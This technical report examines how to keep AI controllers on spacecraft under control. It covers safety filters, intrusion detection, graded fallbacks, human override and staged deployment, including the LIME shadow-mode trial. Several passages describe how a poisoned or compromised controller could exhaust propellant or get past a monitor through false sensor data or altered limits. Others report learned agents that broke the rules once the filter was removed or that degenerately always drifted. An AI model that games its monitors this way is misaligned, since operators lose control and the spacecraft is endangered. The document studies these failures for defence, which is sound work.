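The paper's proof that the thrusters can always enforce the speed limit mistakenly compares the thrust of 1 newton with a required acceleration of about 0.29 m/s², without dividing the thrust by the spacecraft's mass. The available acceleration is only 0.083 m/s². The result still holds because the speed cap of 10 m/s per axis keeps the required acceleration below 0.07 m/s² along any one axis. Engineers who adopt a published safety proof should rework it with their own spacecraft's mass and thrust.

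For inspection, several small spacecraft fly around a larger one and photograph it. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, gave the simulated inspectors these limits:

| Rule | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance from the target's centre | 10 to 1,000 metres |
| Speed along each axis | At most 1 m/s |
| Speed near the target | At most 0.2 m/s plus about 0.2 m/s per 100 metres of distance |
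| Camera angle | At least 30° from the Sun |
| Loss of thrust | No collision for the next 500 seconds |
| Total speed change | At most 20 m/s |

In randomised simulations, a central filter that calculated safe commands for the whole group never failed. When each spacecraft ran its own filter, the spacecraft sometimes broke a safety rule. But the central filter relies on links between the spacecraft, which an attacker can jam. Each spacecraft should therefore keep its own filter for when the group loses contact, with wider margins because it won't know the others' plans.

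The 500 seconds, just over eight minutes, are also far too short for an unattended satellite, because operators may need 4.2 hours to respond. A real mission should require a collision-free path for at least that long, and a parking ellipse can provide one.

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) applies the optimisation filter to a simulated CubeSat with three reaction wheels. The rules cover camera pointing, communication with the ground, temperature, battery charge, rotation rate and wear on the wheels. Torque changes the rotation rate first and the pointing angle later, so the filter must use the second derivative of the angle. The braking example avoids this complication because its barrier function already includes the stopping distance.

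These rules can conflict, for instance when the antenna can only face the ground station if the camera points at the Sun. McQuinn and colleagues let the filter break less important rules at a very high penalty, so it breaks them only when no command satisfies every rule. At least one rule must have no such exception. Sun avoidance for the camera is the obvious candidate, because a missed pass is easier to recover from than a burnt detector. The simulation leaves out the Earth's shadow, so it gives little evidence of how well the battery rule would work on a satellite that spends about a third of each orbit without sunlight.

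Other groups have extended the method, also in simulation. In *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (2026), Meinert, Stadler and colleagues turned ESA's guidelines for close approaches into filters for a spacecraft that grasps a tumbling satellite with a robotic arm. They used separate filters for movement, attitude and the arm, and passed each filter's safe command to the next. *Spacecraft Safe Robust Control Using Implicit Neural Representation for Geometrically Complex Targets* (2025) adds a disturbance observer, which estimates unexpected forces so the controller can compensate. The simulated spacecraft stayed in its safe set despite the disturbances, and each calculation took less than 10 milliseconds.

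That design uses a neural network to represent the target's shape, and some newer filters learn the safe set itself. In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), a learned filter succeeded in 99.2% of 500 simulated dockings and took 16 milliseconds per step. A conventional planner succeeded in 83% and took over 12 seconds per step, too long for real-time control. The learned filter still failed in four dockings, so it does not guarantee success. A learned safe set needs the same protection against poisoning as the controller it supervises, and the two should not share training data or a supplier.

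### From the STARS programme to orbit

AFRL brought much of this work together in Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a three-year programme on satellites that operate close to one another. It combined neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, run time assurance, a control interface for operators and a laboratory for testing them together. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. The programme used optimisation filters for most of its rules and switching filters for limits such as total fuel use.

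Its hardware tests each left part of the problem in simulation:

| Test | What was real | What was simulated | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space processors | Commercial and radiation-tolerant computers | The spacecraft and its motion | The networks and most filters took well under 2 milliseconds |
| Drone laboratory | Flying drones, measurement noise and delays | Orbital motion, scaled down to fit the room | The controller kept to its task and within its limits |
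| Georgia Tech attitude platform | A moving platform and a person with a joystick | The forbidden zone, which a ring represented | The filter kept a laser pointer out of the zone |

The processor times leave ample room in a control loop that runs ten times a second, where 2 milliseconds is 2% of each cycle. Hobbs and colleagues report no times for radiation-hardened processors, the slowest kind, which many long missions use. They also found that the filter finishes sooner when the network's commands are already safe, so engineers should plan for the slowest case, when the commands are unsafe. If the calculation runs over its time limit, the software should send a backup command.

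*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) reports the drone tests in more detail. Drones face air resistance and never follow a commanded path exactly, so the tests exposed the filter to errors that a clean simulation lacks. The tests can't reproduce a thruster fault or radiation damage, and unlike a spacecraft, a drone that breaks a limit can land and try again.

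*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a CubeSat flight that appears to be the AFRL test announced in July 2026. The network chose successive target attitudes and left the wheel commands to the satellite's normal controller. It had to point a sensor within 30° of a set direction and keep it at least 45° from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds the two goals conflicted, and the network prioritized avoiding the Sun over pointing in the set direction.

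That was the right choice, but the network made it without help from the guardrails. Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrails' performance to a later publication. The published flight results therefore show that the network stayed within its limits, but do not yet show the guardrails correcting it.

The filter's position also matters, according to the flight paper, because a filter that can only change target attitudes cannot directly control torque or rotation rate. It therefore has to leave wider margins and intervene more often than necessary. A filter next to the actuators can correct the torque directly. Different suppliers may build the planner and the attitude controller, so a buyer who wants the filter next to the actuators should require access to the low-level commands in the contract.

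### Train the network to stay clear of its limits

Having a run time assurance filter that can stop a bad controller doesn't justify flying one. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) cites a 2023 simulation by Bajenaru and colleagues that compared two ways of choosing what satellites should photograph. A rule-based policy triggered the run time assurance system 6.85% of the time. A policy trained by reinforcement learning never triggered it and photographed slightly more targets on average (34.09 versus 33.77).

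The learned policy's advantage was that it stayed away from the limits without collecting fewer images. The result doesn't show that learned policies are safer in general, since better rules might also have avoided the limits. The policy could still trigger the safeguard in orbit, even though it never did in simulation. But when activations are rare, the spacecraft depends less often on the filter's assumptions, and any activation in flight gives operators a clearer sign that something has changed.

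Training with the filter switched on can have the opposite effect. If the filter always prevents the collision and the network loses no reward for it, the network has no reason to learn to brake. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) measured this in simulated docking. These are results for one learning algorithm, with the filter removed after training:

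| Training | Dockings that succeeded | Steps that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 25.5% | 135 of 359 |
| Without the filter, with a penalty for broken rules | 79.6% | 1.3 of 741 |
| With the filter, without a penalty for its interventions | 0% | 90 of 102 |

The networks that had trained with the filter broke the rules in almost every step when run without it. STARS researchers reached the same conclusion and recommend penalizing the network each time the filter intervenes, so that it learns the safe behaviour itself.

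In the same study, this version of the filter changed the command in practically every step, and none of the three groups docked in more than 3.4% of attempts with it on. The filter kept the spacecraft within the rules largely by preventing it from completing its mission. Engineers should therefore test how often a good controller completes its task with the filter on, as well as whether the filter stops a bad one. If a filter obstructs normal work, operators will be tempted to switch it off.

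### Which assumptions an intruder can break

The guarantee holds for any network, including one that someone has poisoned, provided five assumptions are true:

| Assumption | How it can fail without an attack | What an intruder would need |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics model is correct | The spacecraft gets lighter as it uses propellant | Access to the stored values for mass, thrust or inertia |
| Disturbances stay within a bound | Exhaust from another spacecraft pushes it | Control of another actuator or a payload that can push or turn it |
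| The actuators work | A thruster weakens or a wheel responds late | Access to their power switches or data bus |
| The state estimate is honest | A sensor fails | A way to falsify a measurement, possibly from outside |
| Nobody has altered the monitor | Radiation flips a bit in a limit | Access to its code, or an operator's credentials |

If the network can write only to its own output, an intruder who controls only the network can't break any of these assumptions. In the braking example, the compromised network could output a command for full acceleration in every cycle, and the filter would still stop the spacecraft in time. This protection works even if no one notices that the network is compromised.

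The intruder can still do harm inside the safe set. The inspection spacecraft had enough propellant for 20 m/s of velocity change and could accelerate at 0.083 m/s². A hostile network could use all of that propellant in four minutes by thrusting back and forth along one axis, without going too fast or too close. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs left the fuel limit out of the safe set because a filter that has run out of permitted thrust can't brake. The network therefore needs a smaller propellant budget than the spacecraft, with the rest reserved for the filter and the backup controller. The spacecraft should switch to the backup while it still has enough propellant to reach a parking ellipse.

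Engineers can calculate what happens when the physical assumptions fail. If the thruster in the braking example loses a fifth of its force, stopping from 1 m/s takes 12.5 metres instead of 10. If it responds 20 seconds late, as InnoCube's wheels sometimes did, the spacecraft travels 20 metres before it starts to brake. Engineers can set the safety margin using the weakest thrust and longest delay they consider credible, and the flight software can compare each command with the motion it produces. No margin is enough if an intruder cuts the thruster's power. The only protection is to keep the power switch out of the intruder's reach and, for close approaches, to choose a path that misses the target if all thrust stops.

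A false state estimate is probably the most dangerous of the five, because an attacker may be able to cause it without access to the spacecraft's software. As with the camera and the Sun, an attacker can choose an error larger than the margin $e$. Suppose the spacecraft follows the strictest limit above, 0.8 m/s at a reading of 10 metres, but an attacker has added 5 metres to the reading, so the true distance is only 5 metres. The spacecraft needs 6.4 metres to stop under full braking, so it hits the target at 0.37 m/s. The filter would report no problem until the impact. Like the command checker, the filter needs an independent measurement, and it should use the shorter of the two distances.

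An intruder who can change the monitor doesn't need to feed it false data. The STARS interface lets operators adjust a constraint's value, change its priority or turn it off, and each change reaches the filter in real time. These controls are useful because, according to AFRL's *Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft* (2024), operators can't see the satellite's actions and depend on telemetry, and a rule that suits one mission may obstruct another. But someone with stolen credentials could remove a collision limit with a single valid message.

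Changes to the filter should therefore need the same two approvals as a thruster burn. Operators should be able to tighten any limit quickly, but loosen one only within a range that engineers fixed before launch. The filter also needs the same isolation and signature checks as the flight software.

In the STARS design, scripted commands from the ground can override the network, and the filter can check those commands too. If it does, an intruder in the control centre can't simply order a collision, but operators also can't overrule a filter that is acting on bad data from a broken sensor. When a spacecraft is close to another, the filter should check every routine command, whoever sends it. A separate emergency command, with its own key, two approvals and a short time limit, can bypass the filter.

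## Detect intrusion in flight and return control to a trusted fallback

Limits on an AI's commands work even if nobody knows an intruder controls it. But an intruder who stays on board has time to search for a gap in those limits, use up the propellant budget or copy customers' images. Ending the intrusion requires detecting it first, and for most of each orbit only the satellite's own software can do that.

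### What an onboard detector can observe

Engineers call software that looks for signs of an intruder an *intrusion detection system*. On the Earth-observation satellite from the threat table, it could watch five things:

| What it watches | Possible sign of an intruder | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | The scheduler asks for something it has never asked for before | An unusual but genuine customer order |
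| Data bus | The AI's computer sends a message to the thruster's address | A wrong address after a software update |
| Processor | A new process appears, or the load rises between planning runs | A bug, or a change that operators made |
| Power | The AI's computer draws 6 watts when it should be idling at 2 | A planning run that takes longer than usual |
| Physical behaviour | The orbit changes with no burn in the log | A leaking valve, or more air drag than forecast |

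None of these signs proves an attack. Thummala and colleagues note that radios and power converters on the satellite can cause electrical interference that looks like an intrusion or hides one. The satellite may have only seconds or minutes to decide whether it is under attack, with far fewer measurements than a security team on the ground, which can spend hours comparing logs and asking specialists.

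The detector should also run outside the computers it watches and use data from separate hardware. An intruder who controls the AI's computer can make it report a low processor load, but can't easily change the current that the power unit measures. If the computer reports that it is idle while it draws full power, one of the two readings is wrong. The consulting firm Deloitte has taken this "out-of-band" approach with Silent Shield, a detector on its satellite Deloitte-1, according to Meyers in *AI-Powered On-Orbit Intrusion Detection Becomes a New Line of Defense*. The separation also keeps a fault in the detector from disturbing the payload.

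### Rules, learned models and checks against physics

A **rule** specifies exactly what is allowed, for example that only the flight computer may send messages to the thruster. Rules work better on a spacecraft than in an office because flight software runs the same few programs on a fixed timetable, so engineers can list nearly all the permitted traffic. Rules cause few false alarms, but they miss an intruder who uses only permitted messages, as the KA-SAT intruder did with the operator's own management commands.

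A **learned anomaly detector** builds a model of normal telemetry and reports departures from it. It can detect combinations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as slightly more turns than usual together with a slightly warmer processor. But normal behaviour changes as the satellite ages, and an AI scheduler behaves differently whenever customers want different images. Data on real attacks is also scarce because operators rarely disclose them. Meyers reports that the company Proof Labs has built a replica of the satellite Moonlighter and attacks it to produce training data. A detector trained on this data should recognise attacks similar to those its makers thought of.

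A **check against physics** compares what the commands should have done with what the sensors measure. An intruder who deletes a burn from the log must also falsify the satellite's position data for as long as anyone is tracking it. Such checks can't detect very small effects. In the earlier burn example, drag carried the satellite ahead by 10 metres an hour, or 240 metres a day. An unauthorised backward push of 1 mm/s would add about 260 metres a day in the same direction, much like the effect of air twice as dense as forecast. Thummala and colleagues also say that small pushes can escape detection, but add that a deviation matters only if it uses up the mission's margins or forces a response.

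Meyers gives no detection or false-alarm rates for either product and quotes only their makers on how they work. Silent Shield's flight is evidence that a detector can run on a working satellite, but not of how many attacks it would catch. Until a supplier publishes both rates, the spacecraft should use rules and physics checks to decide when to take control away from the AI. A learned detector can flag something odd, but shouldn't be able to trigger safe mode by itself.

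### Why a 0.1% false-alarm rate is too high

A detector that wrongly raises the alarm in one check out of 1,000 sounds accurate. If it makes one check a minute, it produces

$$1{,}440 \times 0.001 = 1.44$$

false alarms a day. Suppose each one sends the satellite into safe mode and operators need 4.2 hours to bring it back. The satellite then works for an average of 16.7 hours before the next false alarm, so it spends a fifth of its life in safe mode. If a real attack occurs once a year, operators will see about 526 false alarms for each genuine one and will soon stop taking them seriously. A detector that tests 50 readings separately at the same rate would produce 72 false alarms a day.

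Raising the alarm threshold helps, at a price. Suppose the noise in a reading follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the alarm sounds when the reading is too high:

| Threshold | False alarms | Chance that one check catches an attack that adds $4\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| $3.09\sigma$ | 1.44 a day | 82% |
| $4.62\sigma$ | 1 a year | 27% |

The stricter detector still has a 96% chance of catching a lasting attack within ten minutes, if the noise varies independently from minute to minute. It will miss most attacks that last only a minute.

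Engineers could also keep the lower threshold and wait for two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, two consecutive false alarms would occur about once every two years. But errors tend to cluster, because a failing sensor or a crossing of the radiation belts can disturb many readings in succession. If a false alarm has a 30% chance of repeating a minute later, the satellite would have about 110 double false alarms a year. Two alarms of different kinds, such as an unexpected process and an unexplained power draw, are better evidence of an intrusion than the same alarm twice.

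Some damage can happen during the wait for confirmation. At the policy's limit of 1° per second, the satellite can turn 60° in a minute, enough to point the camera at the Sun. The command checker and the light-operated shutter have to prevent that, because a detector that checks once a minute is too slow.

A supplier needs a long record to prove that a detector's false-alarm rate is low. Supporting a claim of less than one false alarm a year with 95% confidence would take three years of running the detector, even if it raised none in that time.

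### A graded response

False alarms do much less harm if the satellite's first reactions are mild. The ladder below is an example for the imaging satellite, and a real mission would need its own triggers:

| Response | Trigger | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Log:** save the data around the event | Any single unexplained sign | Nobody needs to |
| **Restrict:** the AI may take images and reorder them, but not turn the satellite or transmit | Two different kinds of sign within ten minutes, or three rejected commands in one orbit | The flight software, after one quiet orbit and only once a day; otherwise two operators |
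| **Disconnect:** the flight software ignores the AI | Five rejected commands in one orbit, a forbidden message on the data bus, or damage to the model that returns after a reload | Two operators |
| **Conventional control:** fixed software takes over the AI's work | At once if the AI was steering; after one orbit if it was only scheduling | Two operators |
| **Safe mode** | Battery charge or attitude outside its limits, or signs that the conventional software is also faulty or compromised | Two operators |

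Suppose two independent detectors each have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a minute. They would restrict the AI by mistake about 11 times a year, limiting the satellite's service for a total of about 17 hours. If a single alarm from either detector were enough to trigger safe mode, the satellite would lose about 122 days of service a year.

The satellite doesn't have to take the steps in order. At 02:10 the AI's computer draws too much power, and the flight software logs it. At 02:16 an unknown process appears, so the flight software restricts the AI. At 02:31 the AI's computer sends a message to the thruster's address. The bus hardware discards the message, the flight software disconnects the AI, and the satellite turns its panels to the Sun. At 04:06 it starts a simple schedule that operators stored in advance. The operators learn what happened at the next pass and find that the satellite has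 lost some images but is otherwise unharmed.

One operator should be able to move the satellite from AI control toward the trusted fallback, but moving it back should require two operators. An intruder with one stolen account could then interrupt the AI's work but couldn't return control to a compromised AI.

An AI inside the control loop needs a quicker handover, because the wheels need a new torque command every second. The conventional controller should be running in the background with current sensor data, so that it can take over in the next cycle. It must also handle whatever rotation and wheel speeds the AI leaves. If false sensor data caused the problem, the conventional controller also needs different sensors, such as simple Sun sensors on each side of the satellite.

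Boeing (2026) has prototyped an AI application that detects unusual behaviour on a spacecraft, runs quick self-checks and takes preset steps without waiting for the ground. This is not a flight result. Restricting such a system to preset steps is sensible, because engineers can test each step beforehand. They should make sure the spacecraft can survive every step if a false alarm triggers it.

### How false data turns fault protection against the spacecraft

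Fault protection usually has more authority than the AI. It can switch off heaters, change to backup units and interrupt the mission without human approval. An attacker who can falsify one thermometer's readings can therefore trigger such actions without a key, which is why Thummala and colleagues call fault protection an "attack amplifier" in such cases.

If a false reading makes the satellite turn away from the Sun, the battery drains, the heaters lose power and the electronics get cold. Restoring power later may not repair damage from the cold. Thummala and colleagues estimate that physical damage occurs minutes to hours after a thermal limit is exceeded, so operators may learn of the attack too late to prevent it.

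Attackers can also exploit the switch to backup units. Suppose the satellite has two star trackers and an attacker makes the one in use appear faulty. Fault protection switches to the other. If the attacker makes that one appear faulty too, the satellite may stop using both trackers even though they are healthy.

For each automatic response, engineers should ask what happens if the reading behind it is false, and then limit the harm:

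- A mechanical thermostat beside the battery can keep the heater working even if the telemetry reports overheating.
- Before the satellite stops charging, it can compare the battery's voltage with a running count of the current that has flowed in and out.
- After one switch to a backup unit, fault protection can wait for the ground before it writes off the second unit, and rely on simpler sensors in the meantime.

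Each of these precautions can delay or prevent the right response to a genuine fault. The third is a poor choice for a part the satellite can't go several hours without. Requiring agreement between two sensors makes most sense for responses that could do permanent damage, while the satellite can act on a single reading when the response is minor and reversible.

The intrusion detector can be abused in the same way. Someone who can send proposals in the AI's name could get the AI disconnected by sending five bad ones. The operator would lose some images, which is tolerable and is another reason to keep the early steps mild.

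### Safe mode must not relax authentication

An attacker who can't forge a command could still trigger safe mode with a false sensor reading. If safe mode includes the clear mode described earlier, which bypasses authentication, the attacker could then send unauthenticated commands, including any normally blocked commands that safe mode restores.

Safe mode should accept fewer commands than normal operation. Operators need to read telemetry, switch units on and off, load signed software and leave safe mode, but they don't need to upload imaging goals or start the AI. Most satellites in low orbit also don't need to fire a thruster straight away. The separate recovery keys described earlier protect operators against a lockout without giving anyone else access to the satellite.

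The gold image must keep authentication on after any reset, as Thummala and colleagues require. The image dates from before launch, so if it contains its own list of keys, a restart makes every key that operators have since revoked valid again. If it contains its own copy of the authority policy, the AI may regain permissions that operators took away. Current keys, counters and limits should therefore be in separate protected memory that every software version reads. If that memory is damaged, the satellite should accept only the recovery keys.

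A satellite low on power switches off its less important equipment, which Thummala and colleagues warn may include encryption hardware, monitoring and logging. An attacker could drain the battery so that the detector misses an intrusion. Command authentication should stay powered for as long as the receiver does, even if the detector has to run less often.

Leaving safe mode doesn't prove that the intruder has gone. A restart may restore the satellite's services but leave altered settings in place. Before operators reconnect the AI, they should compare hashes of the software, model, policy and key table with those of the copies on the ground.

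### Logs that survive a reset

Investigators of the KA-SAT attack had customers' modems shipped to them from several countries and read the memory chips directly. They couldn't do that with a satellite in orbit, so its log may be the only evidence available.

The log should be in memory that keeps its contents without power and that the AI's computer can't write to. A clock may return to zero after a reset, so each entry should include a restart count and a running number as well as the time. The flight software should write an entry before it acts on an alarm, because the action may be a restart. If the battery allows, it should also disconnect the AI's computer before cutting its power, since the working memory may hold traces of the intruder that are lost without power.

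To reveal later changes, the flight software can link the entries together. For entry $e_i$ it calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash. If anyone alters or removes an old entry, every later value changes. An intruder who controls the flight computer could recalculate the whole chain, so the satellite should send the newest $h_i$ to the ground at every pass. It takes up only 32 bytes, and the intruder can't change the copy that operators already hold. Entries written since the last pass have no such protection.

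Log memory is also limited. At 64 bytes an entry and one entry a minute, a 16-megabyte memory lasts 174 days, but a faulty or hostile program that writes 1,000 entries a second fills it in just over four minutes. Jacob Oakley of the security company Sixgen told Meyers about an in-flight academic experiment whose intrusion detector filled the spacecraft's hard drive with logs, so the team had to shut it down almost immediately. The flight software should therefore give each source a quota, replace repeated entries with a count and reserve space for the first minutes after an alarm. Otherwise, an intruder could overwrite the evidence by causing more alarms.

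### Human override and Autonomy-1

The final safeguard is a command that cuts power to the AI's computer without using the flight software, though operators can send it only during a ground station pass. They can confirm that it worked by checking that the computer's current has dropped to zero, without relying on a report from the AI. They should also test the command in orbit from time to time, since a switch that has gone unused for years may not work when they need it.

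The US asteroid-mining company AstroForge says its Autonomy-1 spacecraft will "complete its entire mission after separation without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The company plans to fly it in Earth orbit in early 2027, with one-way telemetry. Its autonomy software, Solo, will run on top of deterministic flight software, which could provide a fallback if Solo fails.

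A spacecraft may still have a receiver even if operators plan to send it no commands. The receiver would let them intervene if something went badly wrong, instead of only watching.

Leaving out the receiver would block several attack routes in the threat table. Nobody could command the spacecraft from a rogue ground station, misuse an operator's credentials after launch or upload a poisoned model. But it would not remove anything planted before launch in the training data, a software library or the hardware, and it would not prevent false sensor data, including fake navigation signals.

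The operators would lose every remedy that depends on a command. They couldn't return to an older model, revoke a permission or approve a burn, so the policy would lose its "after ground approval" class and have to either allow or forbid each command. Where the last column of the response ladder now requires two operators, the spacecraft would have to reverse the step itself, or the step would be permanent. One false alarm could then end the AI's part of the mission, and a missed intrusion could continue until the spacecraft stopped working.

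AstroForge's previous spacecraft, Odin, provides arguments for both sides. AstroForge's *Odin't* reports that technical trouble at the company's main ground station in Australia, just after the 2025 launch, delayed first contact during the most valuable hours. A spacecraft that doesn't need the ground would have been less exposed to that problem. But AstroForge then planned to command Odin to switch on a power amplifier to strengthen its signal, according to Space.com's *1st private spacecraft to attempt to travel beyond the moon*. A spacecraft without a receiver couldn't receive such a command.

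AstroForge intends to run Solo in shadow mode first, on its spacecraft DeepSpace-2, Wall reports. DeepSpace-2 is to travel with the lunar mission IM-3, which Asianet Newsable's *Space Stocks Had A Stellar Week, But SpaceX Rivals Flew Higher* lists for March or April 2027. Autonomy-1 is to launch on Stoke Space's new Nova rocket, which is due to fly in the first part of 2027 but still has upper-stage tests to complete, according to The Vanguard USA's *Stoke Space moves Nova upper stage to Moses Lake for testing*. If Nova flies on time, Solo could control a spacecraft before its shadow-mode trial has produced any results. AstroForge would do better to wait for those results, because under its current plan it can't correct Solo after launch.

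A very limited receiver would preserve most of the security benefit of having none. It could accept just three authenticated commands, decoded in hardware: cut the AI's power, disable the thruster and stop transmitting. It couldn't accept new software, goals or limits. Someone who stole the key could end the mission but couldn't steer the spacecraft, and AstroForge could still complete the flight without sending a command. Omitting the receiver is easier to justify for a short mission in low orbit, if the spacecraft has no thruster and will soon burn up in the atmosphere.

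## Test the system and extend the AI's authority in stages

Operators need good evidence that an AI works before they let it control a spacecraft, but some of that evidence comes only from flight. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the same circular problem for self-driving cars, where the uncertainty that discourages deployment can be resolved only by deploying. Operators can avoid this problem by extending the AI's authority in steps small enough that a failure at any step does little harm.

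### Six stages and their pass conditions

The stages below are for the scheduler on the imaging satellite, and the numbers are examples:

| Stage | What the AI can do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation | Control a simulated satellite | It breaks no limit in 1,000 simulated weeks with the command checker off, and completes its tasks with the checker on. |
| 2. Recorded telemetry | Nothing; it reads old data from a real satellite | Engineers can explain every case in which it disagrees with what operators did. |
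| 3. Ground hardware | Control a replica of the satellite | Every input has the right place and unit, every answer comes in time, and the replica passes the security tests. |
| 4. Shadow mode in orbit | Nothing; the flight software records its proposals | It makes 3,000 proposals in a row that break no rule, and each matches a rerun on the ground. |
| 5. Advice | Propose commands that operators approve one by one | Operators accept nearly all of them unchanged and catch the bad ones that engineers have planted. |
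| 6. Pre-approved action types | Issue the listed commands by itself | There is no final pass; the AI keeps this authority only while the evidence stays good. |

A working group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office arrived at a similar order. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's nine-level scale, which includes tests with playback of recorded mission data at level 5, on a *flat-sat* (the satellite's electronics on a laboratory bench) at level 6 and on a live spacecraft at level 7. A reviewer shouldn't apply the scale word for word, because the software requirement at level 7 repeats the one at level 3, which covers only early prototypes, although level 6 already requires flight-standard code. The levels also include tests with unusual inputs but don't mention attackers.

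The third pass condition includes timing because a model that works well on the ground can respond too slowly in orbit. ASTREA, a language model, supervised a learned temperature controller on the International Space Station. Mousist (2025) reports that it made temperatures more stable in ground experiments. In orbit, it had problems at first because it responded too slowly for the rapid cycle of heating and cooling.

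For spacecraft that approach each other, Hobbs and colleagues suggest an extra step between simulation and the real manoeuvre. Two satellites fly 50 km apart while their software behaves as if they were 1 km apart, so a mistake that would have caused a collision does no damage.

The advice stage tests the operators as well as the AI. Hobbs and colleagues note that people tend to assume at first that automation is perfect, and an operator who assumes this has no reason to check the AI's advice. A high approval rate may therefore mean that the advice is good or that operators aren't checking it. Testers can distinguish the two by planting errors in the advice, but a few planted errors aren't enough. An operator who catches 20 out of 20 could still miss as many as 14% of errors in the long run, at 95% confidence.

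### LIME: an agent in orbit without command authority

Whitney and Melville took a learned agent as far as the fourth stage on a real satellite, LIME, and describe in detail what went wrong. According to Nanosats.eu's *LIME Spacecraft*, LIME is a 3U CubeSat about 30 cm long that belongs to the company NOVI and launched on 14 January 2025.

Their plan has six phases: training and testing on a digital twin, analysis of how the model makes decisions, tests on a ground engineering model, tests on the satellite, recommendations that people approve one at a time, and autonomous operation in which people approve types of action in advance. They demonstrated the first four. On LIME, the agent ran in a software container that received live telemetry. The agent recorded what it would have done but could not command anything.

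The agent could choose among three actions:

| Action | What the satellite would do | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Cancel all queued tasks | The battery is full, the wheels are slow and nothing needs doing |
| Charge | Turn its solar panels towards the Sun | The battery is low |
| Desaturate | Turn to a set attitude and slow its reaction wheels | The wheels are close to their top speed |

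Wheels need desaturating because they absorb small, steady outside torques by spinning faster, and a wheel at its top speed can no longer steer the satellite in that direction.

Whitney and Melville trained the agent on simulated six-month missions. It earned a reward for the share of the mission that the satellite survived, and a penalty if the battery ran flat or the wheels reached their limit. The simulated satellite slowed its wheels with thrusters. LIME has no thrusters and instead uses magnetorquers, coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field, but the team couldn't add these to the simulation because of repeated errors. They trained the agent with thrusters anyway, reasoning that it only picks general actions. That argument is risky because magnetorquers are far weaker than most thrusters, so an agent that has learned to rely on thrusters may start to slow the wheels too late.

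To see how the agent decided, the team varied the battery charge and the wheel speed, kept the other inputs at normal values and plotted the chosen action. The first version chose almost at random, even in clear-cut cases. The team then made the simulation harder by shrinking the battery and lowering the wheels' top speed, and the retrained agent chose drift whatever the inputs. The reward may be part of the cause. If the simulated satellite usually survives without help, an agent that does nothing earns as much as one that works. Whitney and Melville plan to replace this reward with rewards for useful work.

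They found both patterns by sampling the model on the ground and don't report which actions it chose in orbit. The agent would have failed at the first stage under the pass conditions above. Their paper calls a phase "demonstrated" if they carried it out, whether or not the agent passed, and they intend to repeat the early phases until the agent passes them.

The team found two more faults after launch. Some telemetry was in the wrong columns, so the agent received wheel speeds, for example, as other quantities. Some units differed between the telemetry and the simulation. The team now identifies each value by name instead of position and is building units into the code, but had not yet uploaded the finished version when they wrote. A ground test could have caught both faults. In such a test, engineers send the replica one set of telemetry in which every field has a different, recognisable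 value, then check what arrives at each input of the model.

The team also had too little downlink. To save data, they first sent down only the agent's actions, but then couldn't reliably match those actions to the telemetry behind them. They added the inputs back once they had a larger downlink allowance. Before launch, an operator should reserve enough downlink for both actions and inputs, because reviewers can't tell whether a shadow-mode decision was right without seeing its inputs.

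### What would have happened with the agent in control

An agent that always drifts would have cancelled every task operators queued, so the satellite would have done no useful work from the first day. Its survival would have depended on luck, because a drifting satellite doesn't aim its solar panels, and the power they produce depends on which way it happens to be facing.

Suppose such a satellite has a 40 watt-hour battery charged to 60%, uses 7 watts and gets an average of 4 watts from badly aimed panels. These figures are hypothetical, not LIME's. The battery would lose 3 watt-hours every hour and run flat in eight hours, while the wheels kept gaining speed. If operators took 4.2 hours to respond, the battery would be down to 28%. If they missed two more passes, it would be down to about 5%.

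The command checker would not have helped, because drift is a permitted command and does no harm on its own. The checker can reject a bad command, but it can't send a good one that the AI omits. Fault protection therefore has to point the panels at the Sun when the charge gets low, regardless of what the AI commands.

The misplaced columns could have misled even a well-trained agent. Suppose the battery is at 20% and a wheel is at 90% of its top speed. If the two values are swapped, the agent sees a nearly full battery and a slow wheel, so it would reasonably choose to drift even though charging and desaturation are both urgent. A range check would not catch the swap, because both values are possible fractions.

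Unit errors can be just as hard to spot. A wheel turning at 314 radians per second is at half its 6,000 rpm limit. Software that divides 314 by 6,000 without converting the units gets 5%, so the wheel looks almost idle.

In shadow mode, none of this harmed LIME. But shadow mode hides some of the harm an AI would do. The ordinary software keeps charging the battery, so the agent never has to operate with the battery its own choices would have drained. Engineers should feed the recorded proposals into a simulator to see what state the satellite would be in after a day or a week.

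### What 3,000 clean decisions prove

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, model software failures as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials that each fail with the same probability $p$. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

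$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05,\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For $n = 3{,}000$, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%.

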